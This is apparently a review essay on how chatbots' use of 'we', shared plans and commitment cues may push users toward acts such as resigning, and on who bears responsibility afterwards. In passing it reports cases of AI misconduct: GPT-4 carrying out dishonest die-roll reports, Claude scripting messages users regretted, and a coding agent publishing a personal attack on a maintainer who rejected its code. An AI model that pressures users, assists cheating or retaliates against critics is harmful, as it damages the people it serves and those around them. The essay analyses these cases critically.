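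More recent work shows that a model's use of "we" depends partly on the role a developer gives it. Among people, leaders tend to say "we" more and "I" less than the rest of the group. To test whether models do the same, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, had six models play pairs such as a school principal and a teacher, or a head chef and a sous chef, working on a task together.

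GPT-4.1 used words such as "we", "us" and "our" more in the senior role (3.66% of its words) than in the junior role (2.94%), and used "I" and similar words less (1.66% compared with 2.32%). The shift was slightly smaller in GPT-5, much smaller in two Llama models, and absent in a Qwen model and a Phi model. A developer who tells a model to play a senior career coach may therefore get more "we" without asking for it.

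Models in the senior role were also more persuasive. Qwen 2.5 7B persuaded its partner in 30.9% of conversations when it argued from the senior role, compared with 25.0% from the junior role. But Vijjini and colleagues measured persuasion in separate conversations and didn't check whether it was related to pronoun use. The partner was always another model, so the study can't show how a person would react.

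For *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write both sides of 2,240 short chats between a user and a chatbot. In most of the chats, the chatbot had one habit, such as validating the user's feelings, describing emotions of its own or claiming a romantic relationship with the user. People who read the chats rated how much they liked and trusted the chatbot and how human it seemed. The researchers separated *cognitive trust*, or willingness to rely on the chatbot for information and help, from *affective trust*, or willingness to confide in it.

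In a study of 628 Americans, the chatbots' companionable habits lowered liking (coefficient −0.08) and cognitive trust (−0.13). In a second study of 3,646 people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria, they lowered all four ratings, with coefficients between −0.03 and −0.06. These effects were small. Claims of a relationship with the user tended to lower ratings the most. In the first study, women and older people reacted negatively to the companionable chatbots, while men and younger people showed no significant reaction.

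This is weak evidence against "we", because the relationship claims were romantic, such as "Well, my darling". Some of these chats may have contained a plural pronoun, since the instructions to the model suggested the phrase "with our love", but it would always have come with the romance. "We should check your notice period" implies a far less intimate relationship. The raters were also reading somebody else's conversation, and Anthis and colleagues suggest that humanlike behaviour may seem insincere or threatening from outside even if users enjoy it. In the American study, chatbots that pointed out that they were AI also lost some liking and cognitive trust, so people did not simply prefer a detached chatbot.

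### Tool, advisor, peer or collaborator

A company can suggest a partnership before the model writes anything, by calling it a "collaborator" in advertising or on the opening screen. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) summarizes earlier research in which calling a model a collaborator instead of a tool changed how people judged and used it, even when it behaved identically. Other researchers compared models acting as an advisor, a peer or a decision-maker, and found that the role affected how far people's self-confidence moved towards the confidence the model expressed. These roles probably differ in more than name, because a model that decides has a different job from one that advises.

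Rahman and colleagues tested AI as a "thinking partner" by asking 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the rest read a fixed list of AI-written considerations. The researchers had told the chatbots to help with the reasoning without recommending anything or arguing for any values.

Afterwards, people who had talked to a model gave personal values, mainly self-advancement, more weight relative to social values than the others did. The differences were moderate (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) and had almost disappeared by the next task. The model was presented as a thinking partner to everyone who talked to it, so the experiment can't show what effect that label had. But it does show that a model can influence how people weigh a decision without recommending anything. After such a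 conversation, the woman deciding whether to resign might, at least for a while, think more about her career and less about her colleagues.

Rahman and colleagues also found that people's opinions of the model didn't predict how far their priorities shifted. Ratings of liking and trust, such as those in the simulated chats, may therefore be a poor guide to how much a chatbot influences people. For example, someone could find a chatbot's "we" irritating and still go along with the plan.

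### Telling the pronoun apart from warmth and role

Real chatbots often combine "we" with sympathy and a friendly role, so it is hard to tell which of these affects the user. Warmth and similarity may be enough to make people feel close to a chatbot. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues had people chat with two versions of GPT-4 or GPT-4.1. The participants knew that both were AI. In the last of three experiments, one version imitated the participant's own personality and the other its opposite. The 100 participants felt closer to the version that resembled them. The researchers didn't control the pronouns, so one version may also have used "we" more often.

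The effect of "we" can also be confused with the effect of vagueness. Yin, Wakslak and Joshi, in *"I" Am More Concrete Than "We"*, found that speakers who use more concrete language also use more "I" relative to "we". Someone who compares "I" and "we" replies from ordinary conversations may therefore partly be comparing specific answers with general ones. Packard and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by changing almost nothing but the pronouns.

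The same method would work for a language model's advice about the resignation letter:

| What the researcher varies | One group reads | The other group reads |
|---|---|---|
| **The pronoun alone** | "You and I could read the letter once more." | "We could read the letter once more." |
| **The pronoun and who takes part** | "You could read the letter once more." | "We could read the letter once more." |
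| **Warmth** | "You could read the letter once more." | "That sounds like an awful week. You could read the letter once more." |
| **The role label** | "You could read the letter once more", from "your advisor" | The same sentence, from "your partner" |

The first two rows test different things. "You and I" already says the model is taking part, so any difference in the first row comes from the word "we". In the second row, "we" also adds the model as a reader, so an effect could come from the claim that the model is helping. That claim is true if the woman has pasted in the letter or given an agent access to it. If she hasn't, the model can't read it. A good experiment would include both cases.

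None of the experiments described here changes only whether a current language model uses an inclusive "we" and then measures what people do. Fitzsimons and Kay changed only the word, but not in a chatbot's replies, and they measured how close people thought a relationship was. Carr and Walton measured behaviour, but they changed who gave the tip as well as the wording. To find out how "we're doing this tonight" affects someone about to resign, researchers would need to record whether she sends the letter, how long she waits, and whether she checks her contract first.

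## How a shared plan makes a person follow through

At ten o'clock the woman with the resignation letter has done nothing she can't take back, but by eleven she may have sent it. In that hour, a chat model might ask her to open a blank email, get her to say when she'll send the letter, settle on eleven, write three drafts and tell her it's ready when she is. None of this forces her to send it, but psychologists have studied steps like these for decades, and most of the steps seem to make following through somewhat more likely. The studies were mostly of people who were dealing with other people or working alone.

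### A small first step

The foot-in-the-door technique means asking for something small before asking for something bigger. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published two experiments on it in 1966, which Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* describes in detail. In the first, a caller asked women in Palo Alto, California, a few questions about household soaps. Three days later the women got a second call, asking them to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to count and classify their household products. Of the women who had answered the questions, 52.8% agreed to the visit, compared with 22% of women who were getting their first call. Among women who had agreed to answer questions but were never asked any, 33.3% agreed to the visit, so doing the small thing seems to matter more than agreeing to it.

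In the second experiment, researchers asked some residents to put a three-inch safe-driving sign in a window. Two weeks later, different researchers asked residents to allow a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in their front yards. Of those first asked to display the small sign, 76% agreed, compared with fewer than 20% of those who had received no earlier request. When the first request had been for a petition or a sign about another cause, 47% agreed.

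These percentages include people who turned down the first request. That makes the comparison fairer, because people who agree to a small request may just be agreeable and would have said yes to the larger one anyway.

The best recent estimate of the effect is smaller than the yard-sign results. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) combined 217 results from 31,242 people. In foot-in-the-door studies that asked for help or donations, the first request raised later compliance by 0.44 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.59). But this was the only kind of study in which one good deed reliably led to another. In studies that measured bad behaviour, people who had just done something good behaved somewhat worse afterwards.

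The figure applies only loosely to resigning, which isn't a favour to anyone, but the reasons behind the effect may apply better. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, concluded that several processes combine to produce the effect, including consistency, commitment and self-perception, which means inferring what sort of person you are from what you have just done. A woman who has typed her manager's address into a blank email may start to think of herself as someone who is leaving.

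### Saying what you intend

The psychologist Robert Cialdini popularized the idea that consistency can be used to persuade people, because those who have said they will do something feel pressure to do it, especially if they said it in front of others.

*The Sense of Commitment* (Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich, 2016) describes an experiment that tested this with young children. A child and an adult did something together, sometimes after explicitly agreeing to, and then something more enticing came up. Children who had agreed were less likely to leave. When they did leave, they more often took their leave properly, looked back nervously or returned after a short time.

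The figures for adults are harder to interpret. *If-then planning* (Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer, 2021) reports a correlation of 0.53 between people's intentions and what they later do, which is strong by the standards of psychology. Yet only about half the people who want to exercise do it. The correlation also can't show that *stating* an intention makes any difference, because someone who says she will resign may already have decided to.

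The woman's "OK. Eleven." is a public statement only in a weak sense. Nobody whose opinion she cares about will read it, unless she cares what the model thinks of her. If she then tells her sister "we're sending it at eleven", she has stated the model's plan to a real audience.

### A time and a place

Psychologists call "I want to resign" a goal intention. "If it's eleven o'clock, then I'll press send" is an *implementation intention*, a decision made in advance to do a particular act in a particular situation. Bieleke and colleagues explain that such a plan makes the person quicker to notice the situation and ties the act to it so closely that the act can start more or less automatically.

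Estimates of the effect have shrunk. Gollwitzer and Sheeran's *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006) combined 94 tests and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer combined 642 tests in 2024. According to The Behavioral Scientist's *implementation intentions*, their average was 0.36 across all outcomes and 0.27 for behaviour. Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, and correcting for this gave an overall average of 0.35 by one method and 0.15 by another. Setting a time probably does help people act, but by much less than the 2006 figure suggested. It helps most when people already badly want the goal.

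Someone with a plan can still drop it when the penalty for following it is large enough. Bieleke and colleagues describe experiments by Legrand and others in which 240 students had to pick matching cards as fast as possible. The card that appeared first was the quickest choice, but picking it brought a penalty. When the penalty was having to press the space bar repeatedly, students with an if-then plan picked that card about as often at the end (77%) as at the start (74%), while the rate for students with only a goal fell from 73% to 63%. When the penalty was losing money, students with a plan gave up too, and their rate fell from 72% to 31%.

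This is only partly reassuring about the resignation, because the students paid the penalty repeatedly and could learn from it, while the woman will resign once and face the consequences afterwards. At a quarter to eleven she has only an uneasy feeling, which is more like pressing the space bar than losing money.

The researchers worded the students' plans, so a plan can work even if it was someone else's idea. A plan can also be to hold off on acting, as in "If I'm still unsure at eleven, I'll leave it in drafts until morning."

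### The feeling that someone is counting on you

Everything described so far would work with just a diary and an alarm clock. A partner, or something that talks like one, may also make the person feel relied on.

Michael and colleagues call this feeling the *sense of commitment*. It can arise when one party wants an outcome and a second party's contribution is crucial to it. The second party has a sense of commitment to the extent that she is motivated by her belief that the first expects her contribution. No one needs to have promised anything. In their example, Victor is standing by the button in a lift when Carla comes running towards the closing doors, and he may feel that he has to hold them for her.

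In another example, Sam is tidying his living room and picks up a ball, and his dog bounds over to play. Sam doesn't want to play, but he may now feel that he ought to, even though the dog can't enter into a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense. Michael and Salice make the same point about machines in *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*: people can feel and act committed even when, if asked, they would deny that any commitment exists. So the woman can feel expected to act even if the chat model expects nothing, as long as she responds as if it did.

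Unlike a promise, the feeling also comes in degrees, and it grows stronger with repetition, reliance and effort. Michael and colleagues illustrate this with Gilbert's story of Polly and Pam, two factory workers who have fallen into the habit of smoking together in their coffee break. Polly will feel worse about not turning up if they have done this for years, if Pam has stopped bringing a lighter because Polly always has one, or if Pam climbs five flights of stairs to get there.

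Székely and Michael (2018), in *Investing in Commitment*, tested the claim about effort with a video game. Two players steered a snake to collect apples, one controlling left and right and the other up and down. The apples came more and more slowly, so each round got duller until the participant pressed a button to end it. Before each round, the partner had to decipher a string of either three or twelve distorted characters to unlock the game. In reality, the partner was always an algorithm, and the deciphering was an animation.

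In *The Perception of a Robot Partner's Effort Elicits a Sense of Commitment*, Székely, Powell and colleagues later ran the same game with people who believed they were playing with the iCub, a humanoid robot in Genoa. Each version had 26 participants in the final analysis. The table shows the average number of seconds they kept playing after a hard string and after an easy one.

| Who seemed to do the deciphering | Hard string | Easy string | Difference in standard deviations |
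|---|---|---|---|
| **A person they had just met** | 85.5 | 78.3 | 0.48 |
| **A program, and they knew it** | 99.1 | 98.1 | 0.10, could be chance |
| **The participants themselves** | 82.7 | 85.3 | 0.11 the other way, could be chance |
| **The iCub robot** | 83.5 | 74.0 | 0.54 |

People kept going seven to ten seconds longer when a person or a robot seemed to have worked hard for them. When they knew the partner was only a program, its apparent effort made almost no difference.

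A chatbot user also knows that it is a program, so the second row is a reason to doubt that a model's three drafts would put much pressure on the woman. But the program in that game was silent. Participants in the robot version saw only two short videos of the iCub before playing with the same algorithm, and that was enough to produce the effect. Székely and colleagues expected that a body in the room would strengthen the effect, and that talking would too. They cite earlier work in which people treated a computer agent more like a person after an opening exchange of words. A chatbot has no body, but it does talk. These results don't show whether people would respond to it as they did to the robot or the silent program.

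Related experiments mostly had similar results. In *Effort and performance in a cooperative activity are boosted*, people worked harder and longer, and earned more points, when their partner seemed to be trying harder. In *The fruits of our labour*, people drummed alongside two partners, then pressed the space bar to charge batteries for each. They pressed about 246 times for the partner who had kept time with them and 210 times for the one who hadn't. The gap was wider when they believed the partner who hadn't kept time could have adapted but chose not to. The effect may therefore be weaker with chatbots, which adapt to everyone and don't seem to be doing anybody a favour.

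In *A Humanoid Robot's Effortful Adaptation Boosts Partners' Commitment*, Vignolo, Powell and colleagues (2022) found, as they had expected, that people put more effort into demonstrating a task to the iCub robot when it adapted to them. However, this happened only if they had first dealt with the robot when it didn't adapt.

The most recent test, reported in the Bial Foundation's *Does the perception of joint effort increase our willingness to persist* (2026), gives weaker support. Michael's team had people watch a partner decipher easy or hard strings of characters, then do a monotonous attention task themselves. The main analyses showed no clear difference between the hard and easy strings. A closer analysis found that people slowed down more after making a mistake if the partner seemed to have worked hard. The team takes this as a sign that people were concentrating harder on carrying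 on.

None of these partners was a language model, and the robot experiments came before chatbots that could hold a long conversation about someone's job. The experiments measured whether people kept playing a dull game or took care over a demonstration, which are different kinds of act from resigning. *The Compass of Commitment* (Kaufmann, Fanghella and Michael, 2025) describes the sense of commitment as shielding people from distractions and temptations on the way to a goal. If the goal is to resign by eleven, the woman's second thoughts may feel like a temptation to resist.

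### The growing cost of backing out

By a quarter to eleven the woman has said yes several times, and it is harder to say no than it was at ten. According to Michael and colleagues, people foresee that if they let a partner down, they may feel guilty or ashamed, and the partner may be angry and tell others. This makes backing out less attractive, much as a fine in a contract would.

Some people will pay to avoid being in that position. Michael and colleagues describe an experiment in which one player could divide $10 with a stranger or pay $1 to leave the game with $9. Players could keep the whole $10, so leaving made no financial sense, but many left. They didn't leave when the stranger would never know there had been money to share. They seem to have wanted to avoid disappointing someone who was expecting something.

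A chatbot won't be angry if the woman closes the chat window, and it can't damage her reputation with her friends. If she remembers this, the pressure to follow through may vanish. It will be harder to remember if the chatbot keeps saying that it is with her and that they have come this far.

The time she has spent on the letter might also keep her going. In the snake game, though, people's own effort in deciphering the characters didn't make them play longer. Székely and Michael take this as evidence against the *sunk cost* explanation, in which people carry on to avoid wasting what they have already put in. But deciphering twelve characters takes little effort, so the result is weak evidence about someone who has spent an hour rewriting a resignation letter.

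Engineers have considered deliberately making it harder to back out. Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues (2019), in *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction*, use the example of Rackham, a robot that guided visitors round a space museum from 2002 to 2005. They distinguish two kinds of expectation. You are surprised when a friend who always orders beer orders wine, but you may reproach her if she doesn't give up her seat to an old man on the subway. Commitments create expectations of the second kind, and the engineers suggest that a robot should be able to act on them.

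The robot guide would first say where it was going and ask the visitor to follow, then keep checking that the visitor was there. If the visitor stopped, the robot would stop too, look back and wait, so that the visitor realized he was supposed to be following. Then it would go over and ask if everything was all right. If it had been going too fast, it would apologize and slow down. The researchers hadn't built this when they described it, though Rackham already kept track of whether a visitor had agreed to the tour.

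Designers have good reasons to want this. *Feeling Committed to a Robot* argues that people who feel committed will be more patient when a robot works badly, more watchful when it works so well that they get bored, and more willing to teach it. In a museum, a visitor who follows out of politeness loses a few minutes. In an agent with a timer, the same behaviour could be a message at 11:01: "Everything all right? We said eleven." The message would be true about the plan, and it would probably put more pressure on her than anything else that evening. A chat model that runs only when she writes can't send it, but it can say much the same thing as soon as she types "I'm not sure".

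### Messages that people sent and regretted

The closest evidence from real conversations with a language model is about messages. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They wanted to find out how often a conversation could lead people to believe something false, make judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values, which they call *action distortion*.

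A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are. So the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for action distortion, which they judged by how much the user handed over to the model:

- **None:** the model helps with low-stakes or technical tasks, and the user stays in charge.
- **Mild:** the user asks for direction on small things, such as "should I send this now?"
- **Moderate:** the user regularly hands over significant but isolated decisions.
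- **Severe:** the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but this is a fairly loose test because the scale has only four levels.

Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations showed severe potential for action distortion. Moderate and severe cases together numbered 13,172, or about 0.9% of the 1.5 million conversations. In most of these, the user had asked for directions, and the model typically wrote a complete script that the user seemed to follow without changes. Personal relationships were the most common subject, followed by work and careers. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages word for word and told users when to send them,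 for example "send at 18h".

Sharma and colleagues then looked for signs that people had acted against their values, and found them in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270. In one group of about 50, users had messaged people they were dating, former partners or relatives, using wording that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many soon regretted it. The published summary illustrates what they wrote with phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", which aren't exact quotations. Some users reported arguments, rejection or being blocked.

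These cases show that people send what a model writes for them and that some regret it, but not how common regret is. The researchers used regret as one of the signs for finding cases, so it was bound to be frequent among them. They didn't count people who were happy with the message they sent, or people who regretted it but never came back to tell Claude. Because of that second group, the researchers think the true rate is probably higher than the one they measured.

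The study also didn't record whether Claude said "we". The summaries mention commands such as "send this" and "do this now", which sound more like a boss than a partner. Signs of actual harm were most strongly associated with users treating Claude as an authority or being emotionally attached to it. Partner language might encourage attachment, but that is a guess. Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion, so their approval at the time doesn't reliably predict whether they will be glad later.

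### From ten o'clock to eleven

The table shows how the woman's evening might go with a chat model, and how much of this researchers have observed with language models.

| What happens | Evidence from people | Evidence with language models |
|---|---|---|
| **She opens a blank email because the model asks her to** | 0.44 standard deviations, for requests to help or donate | Inferred |
| **She types "OK. Eleven."** | Intentions go with later behaviour, but the effect of stating them is unclear | Inferred |
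| **The plan becomes "at eleven, press send"** | 0.27 for behaviour, before correcting for unpublished studies | Claude has given users times for sending messages; nobody measured the effect |
| **The model says it has the drafts ready and is with her** | About half a standard deviation with a person or a humanoid robot, almost nothing with a known program | Inferred |
| **She has doubts but doesn't want to back out** | People pay to avoid disappointing someone | Inferred |
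| **She sends the letter as the model wrote it** | | Shown for personal messages, with some regret |

Adding up the numbers in the middle column would be a mistake because they come from different tasks, the steps may overlap, and anyone who reaches the fourth step was probably already keen to resign. None of these experiments takes someone through the whole sequence with a language model.

The first three steps also don't depend on partner language. A careful advisor could ask the woman to open her contract, say what she wants and choose a time to decide. "We" and "I'm with you" add the sense that someone is counting on her. Of all the steps, this one has the weakest evidence when people know they are dealing with a program. If it does work with chatbots, it probably works best on someone who has used the same one for months, since repetition strengthens the feeling between people.

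If an agent has access to her email and she has told it to send the letter at eleven, the letter goes out unless she stops it. Even a slight reluctance to let the agent down, or to admit that she has changed her mind, could keep her from stopping it, and she would lose the job. If the agent needs a fresh "yes" from her at eleven, the same reluctance has to be strong enough to make her type it.

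## Who bears responsibility when a person and an AI act together

Suppose the woman sends the email at night and regrets it by morning. She tells her sister, "We sent it last night." If the chat model had no access to her email, this isn't true, but it may be a comfort to say because it implies that she didn't act alone. The same comfort was available before she sent it. If she felt then that the decision was only partly hers, she may have taken less care over it.

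Some researchers have tested parts of this worry by asking people to divide the blame for a mistake, and others by watching what people did when they could hand a task to a machine. The results seem at first to conflict.

### Dividing the blame afterwards

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked people to imagine a bank's loan team made up of either two employees or one employee and an AI system. An internal investigation found that the team had made a mistake, but nothing in the story showed which member had caused it. Participants used sliders to rate one employee's share of the responsibility out of 100. That employee was the participant in some versions and someone else in others.

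| Study and sample | Who the employee was | The mistake | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First, 302 people** | The participant | Discriminating against applicants | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| **Second, 602 people** | Someone else | Falsifying clients' finances | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| | Someone else | Misnumbering files | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| **Third, 296 people** | The participant | Lending more than clients could repay | 58.9 | 48.5 |
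| **Fourth, 601 people** | The participant | Discriminating against applicants | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| | Someone else | Discriminating against applicants | 64.1 | 55.1 |

In every comparison, people put more responsibility on the employee when the teammate was an AI. The smallest gap was 7 points and the largest was 13 or 14, depending on whether the score for falsified finances was 64.6 or 65.6 (the article gives both). This is surprising because people usually protect themselves from blame and are often quick to blame machines.

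Nyilasy and colleagues think responsibility shifts to the human because people see an AI as having little autonomy. The AI works within limits set by somebody else, so the human seems to be the one who could have questioned or overruled a decision. In the second study, participants rated the employee's autonomy relative to the teammate at about 71 out of 100 when the teammate was an AI, and 53 when it was a colleague. This difference statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which responsibility shifted. But participants rated autonomy after dividing the responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings to fit the blame they had just assigned.

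Two other explanations had less support. People with an AI teammate didn't feel a greater threat to their worth at work. They rated the AI as having less of a mind than a human colleague, but those ratings didn't predict how they divided the responsibility.

No participant in these studies had actually approved a loan, all the stories were about banks, and the researchers didn't preregister their predictions. They also described every pair as a team, so the studies show the effect of changing the partner but not the wording. None of the studies included an employee who worked alone. In the last two, participants judging themselves still gave the AI 41 to 44 points. Someone who had approved the loans alone would have had no teammate to give points to. Compared with working alone, having an AI teammate may therefore still reduce a person's sense of responsibility, though by less than having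 a human teammate would.

If the autonomy explanation is right, partner language could weaken the effect. A model that outputs "I think we should turn this one down" sounds more autonomous than one that outputs a score, so people might hold it more responsible. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest comparing an AI presented as an advisor with one presented as a co-decider, but they haven't done so.

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, used real money and included people who decided without advice. Each decider could keep 100 points, worth £4, or keep 60 and let 40 go to a carbon-offset scheme. Some first read advice, written by a person or by GPT-4, urging one choice or the other. Then 633 evaluators could spend points to punish deciders, who lost three points for every one spent.

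Selfish deciders who had read no advice lost about 16 points on average. Those who had read advice to be selfish lost 13, about a fifth less, whether the advice came from a person or from GPT-4. Those who were selfish despite advice to be generous lost about 18.

The evaluators also divided 100 points of responsibility between decider and advisor. They gave selfish deciders about 64 points for following the AI's advice and 62 for following a person's. The bank studies also found that people hold a human more responsible when the other party is an AI, but the difference here is tiny, and the researchers treat it as exploratory. The evaluators knew who had written the advice and what it recommended but never read it, so a friendly "we" in it couldn't have influenced them.

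### Feeling free to act beforehand

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied how people act before anyone blames them. They paid participants to report ten die rolls, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six, so participants could earn more by lying. When people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest.

Other participants had a machine report for them. Some told it exactly what to report for each number rolled, and about 75% of them were honest. Some chose example data for it to learn from, and about half picked the honest examples. The rest set a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and only about 15% chose full accuracy. The rates were nearly the same in a second experiment among people who chose to delegate rather than report the rolls themselves.

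In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's statement about a study by Köbis and colleagues, Zoe Rahwan says that AI creates "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions". Her reading is reasonable, but the experiments recorded what people did, not how responsible they felt. Köbis and colleagues also asked participants about their moral emotions, but couldn't find a clear interpretation of the answers.

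The distance doesn't seem to depend much on whether the helper is a machine. When people wrote instructions in plain language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked for no more from a language model than from a person. In a similar task about declaring income for tax, they asked for slightly more cheating from the model, telling it to declare 83% of their income on average, compared with 85% for a person. The largest difference came from letting people give vague instructions, such as turning a dial towards profit instead of writing "report a six".

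A shared plan can be vague in the same way. "Let's make sure these expenses come out right" lets a user hope for a false claim without asking for one. Whether the claim gets made also depends on the helper. In the die task, GPT-4 carried out 93% of the requests for full cheating, while people carried out 42%, even though the researchers paid them to comply. The models in these tests are now old, so current ones may refuse more often.

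None of this work varied what people called the AI. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) came closer to doing so in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. They gave 813 human resources and finance managers up to five documents to review, all with deliberate errors. One group read that they themselves had drafted the documents with an AI tool. A second group read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an "AI employee" who reported to them, and a third that they came from a human employee called Alex.

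Over the whole sample, the description made no measurable difference. It did affect managers who said their companies already list AI agents on their organization charts, a group that made up 23% of managers in the researchers' larger survey. The ALEX-3 version led these managers to put about 9 points less responsibility on themselves and 8 points more on the AI than the tool version did. Their accuracy score for finding errors was about 0.37 with the ALEX-3 version, compared with 0.44 with the tool version. About 72% asked for someone else to review the documents, compared with 50%, although they lost money if the request was unnecessary.

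In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compares the practice to naming a spreadsheet Steve. People usually blame themselves when they make a mistake in a spreadsheet, but if they call the spreadsheet Steve for long enough, they may start to think Steve made the mistake.

The story changed who did the work as well as what the AI was called, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label. Managers in the tool group read that "you used an AI tool", while in the other version ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months and had written the drafts itself. The subgroup was also small, probably about 60 managers for each version. But if the result holds up, it suggests that a label has little effect until an organization behaves as if it were true.

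Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais (2026), in *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies, without suggesting the words "tool" or "teammate" to them. Most were comfortable with a model that made suggestions while a person decided. One user-experience researcher said that once a model feels like a collaborator, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". Some teams held back systems that worked well because they couldn't settle who owned the outcome. Others liked having a model as a teammate for brainstorming, as long as the final reasoning was clearly a person's. The interviews don't establish whether these worries are justified.

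These findings can all be true, partly because they concern different moments. Köbis and colleagues studied people before they acted, when a helper can make it easier to go ahead. Participants in the bank studies assigned blame afterwards, when people look for whoever could have stopped the mistake and settle on the human. Similarly, a driver may speed more readily because his passenger keeps saying "we're late", and still accept responsibility for a crash because he was driving.

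The studies also make different comparisons, since Köbis and colleagues compared delegating a task with doing it oneself, and Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one. A loan officer might take nearly all the responsibility when she works alone, 56 points with an AI teammate and 45 with a human colleague. She would feel less responsible with the AI than alone, but more responsible than with a colleague. Only the 56 and 45 come from the studies, but the evidence doesn't rule out this pattern.

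This would be a bad combination for the woman. At eleven o'clock she feels that she isn't deciding alone, but by morning everyone, including her, thinks the decision was hers. A full sense of responsibility would have helped her most before she sent the letter.

### Encouraging someone else's wrong

On the sliders used in these experiments, assigning more responsibility to one party leaves less for the other. Leib and colleagues point out that such a scale may encourage people to see responsibility as a fixed total. Courts don't have to treat it that way. If two people plan a robbery and carry it out together, a court can hold each of them fully responsible.

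American courts have a rule for people who take part in somebody else's tort, which is a civil wrong that can lead to an order to pay compensation. It appears in section 876 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of case law. The section concerns harm to a third person. According to Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, it makes someone liable in three situations. Suppose the woman, now out of a job, publishes a false story that her manager stole from the company, and a friend is involved:

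- The friend and she planned it together, which makes it a common design.
- The friend knew that publishing it would wrong the manager, and gave her substantial help or encouragement.
- The friend gave her substantial help and also broke a duty of his own, for instance by handing over the manager's confidential file.

In the second situation, the friend could be responsible without sharing her intention or being jointly committed to anything. Saying "go on, we'll show him" might be enough, if it encouraged her and the friend knew the story was false. The friend's part wouldn't excuse hers. Courts can sometimes make each wrongdoer liable for the whole loss and leave them to settle the shares between themselves, in which case saying "we did it" would be more an admission that both were at fault than an excuse for either.

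If a chat model had written "we'll show him", the manager would have to sue the company behind it, since a court can't order a model to pay. He would probably struggle to prove that anyone at the company knew about this particular wrong. In California, the company couldn't avoid liability just by arguing that the model acted autonomously, because AB 316, a law approved in 2025, bars that defence. The law applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, so the woman couldn't rely on that argument either.

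Section 876 helps the woman less with her resignation, because she both received the encouragement and suffered the loss. Users who die after a chatbot has encouraged them are in the same position, so their families have to rely on other claims, such as negligence or defective design.

### When the plan only looks shared

Yao wants courts to decide cases like these by examining how the person and the AI planned what happened. Agents produce what he calls a *functional illusion* of shared activity, though he doesn't claim that an AI can act jointly with anyone in the full sense. They adjust to feedback, break a user's goal into steps and keep track of it over time, so users treat them as partners, delegate more and check less. Harm becomes likely when a user thinks they share a plan with the agent but the agent is doing something else.

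Yao bases this on Bratman's 1992 paper, though the five conditions he takes from it are closer to Bratman's later list. They leave out the 1992 paper's commitment to help the other do their part. Yao also writes as if joint action requires all five, which Bratman no longer claims.

Yao changes Bratman's account in a way that makes it look easier for an AI agent to qualify as a participant. For Bratman, Ruth intends that she and Sam move the table by way of Sam's *intention*. In Yao's version, each participant intends the goal by way of the other's *execution*, and an agent can execute a step, whatever it intends. Yao's legal argument depends little on this change, because he uses Bratman to explain why courts already care about control, permission and reliance, not to derive the rules.

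Yao distinguishes three types of interaction: using AI purely as a tool, collaborating with it, and *autonomous drift*, in which the AI acts on its own. Collaboration can run in either direction, so it takes up two of the table's four rows.

| What happens | Example | What Yao compares it to |
|---|---|---|
| **The person controls each step** | Using a calculator | An ordinary product, which may be defective or lack a warning |
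| **The person sets a goal and the AI chooses how to reach it** | Asking an agent to book the cheapest flight | Hiring an independent contractor |
| **The AI recommends and the person acts** | Lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented | Relying on a professional consultant |
| **The AI pursues an aim nobody gave it** | A companion chatbot turns a conversation towards self-harm unasked | An employee who abandons the job for business of his own |

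Yao classifies each harmful step separately, using the log of what the user asked and what the AI did. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had told it to find bugs, respond to other programmers and write a blog, which counts as setting a goal. Yao sees the agent's turn to attacking a critic as a move towards drift. The operator may still share the blame for giving the agent so much freedom and not reading the post before it was published.

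In a clear case of drift, Yao would free the user from liability and hold the developer strictly liable, so the victim wouldn't have to prove carelessness. This would partly address Löhr's worry that nobody is answerable for what a chatbot says. But the proposal relies on logs that the company usually keeps, so Yao would have courts count missing or selective records against whoever controlled them.

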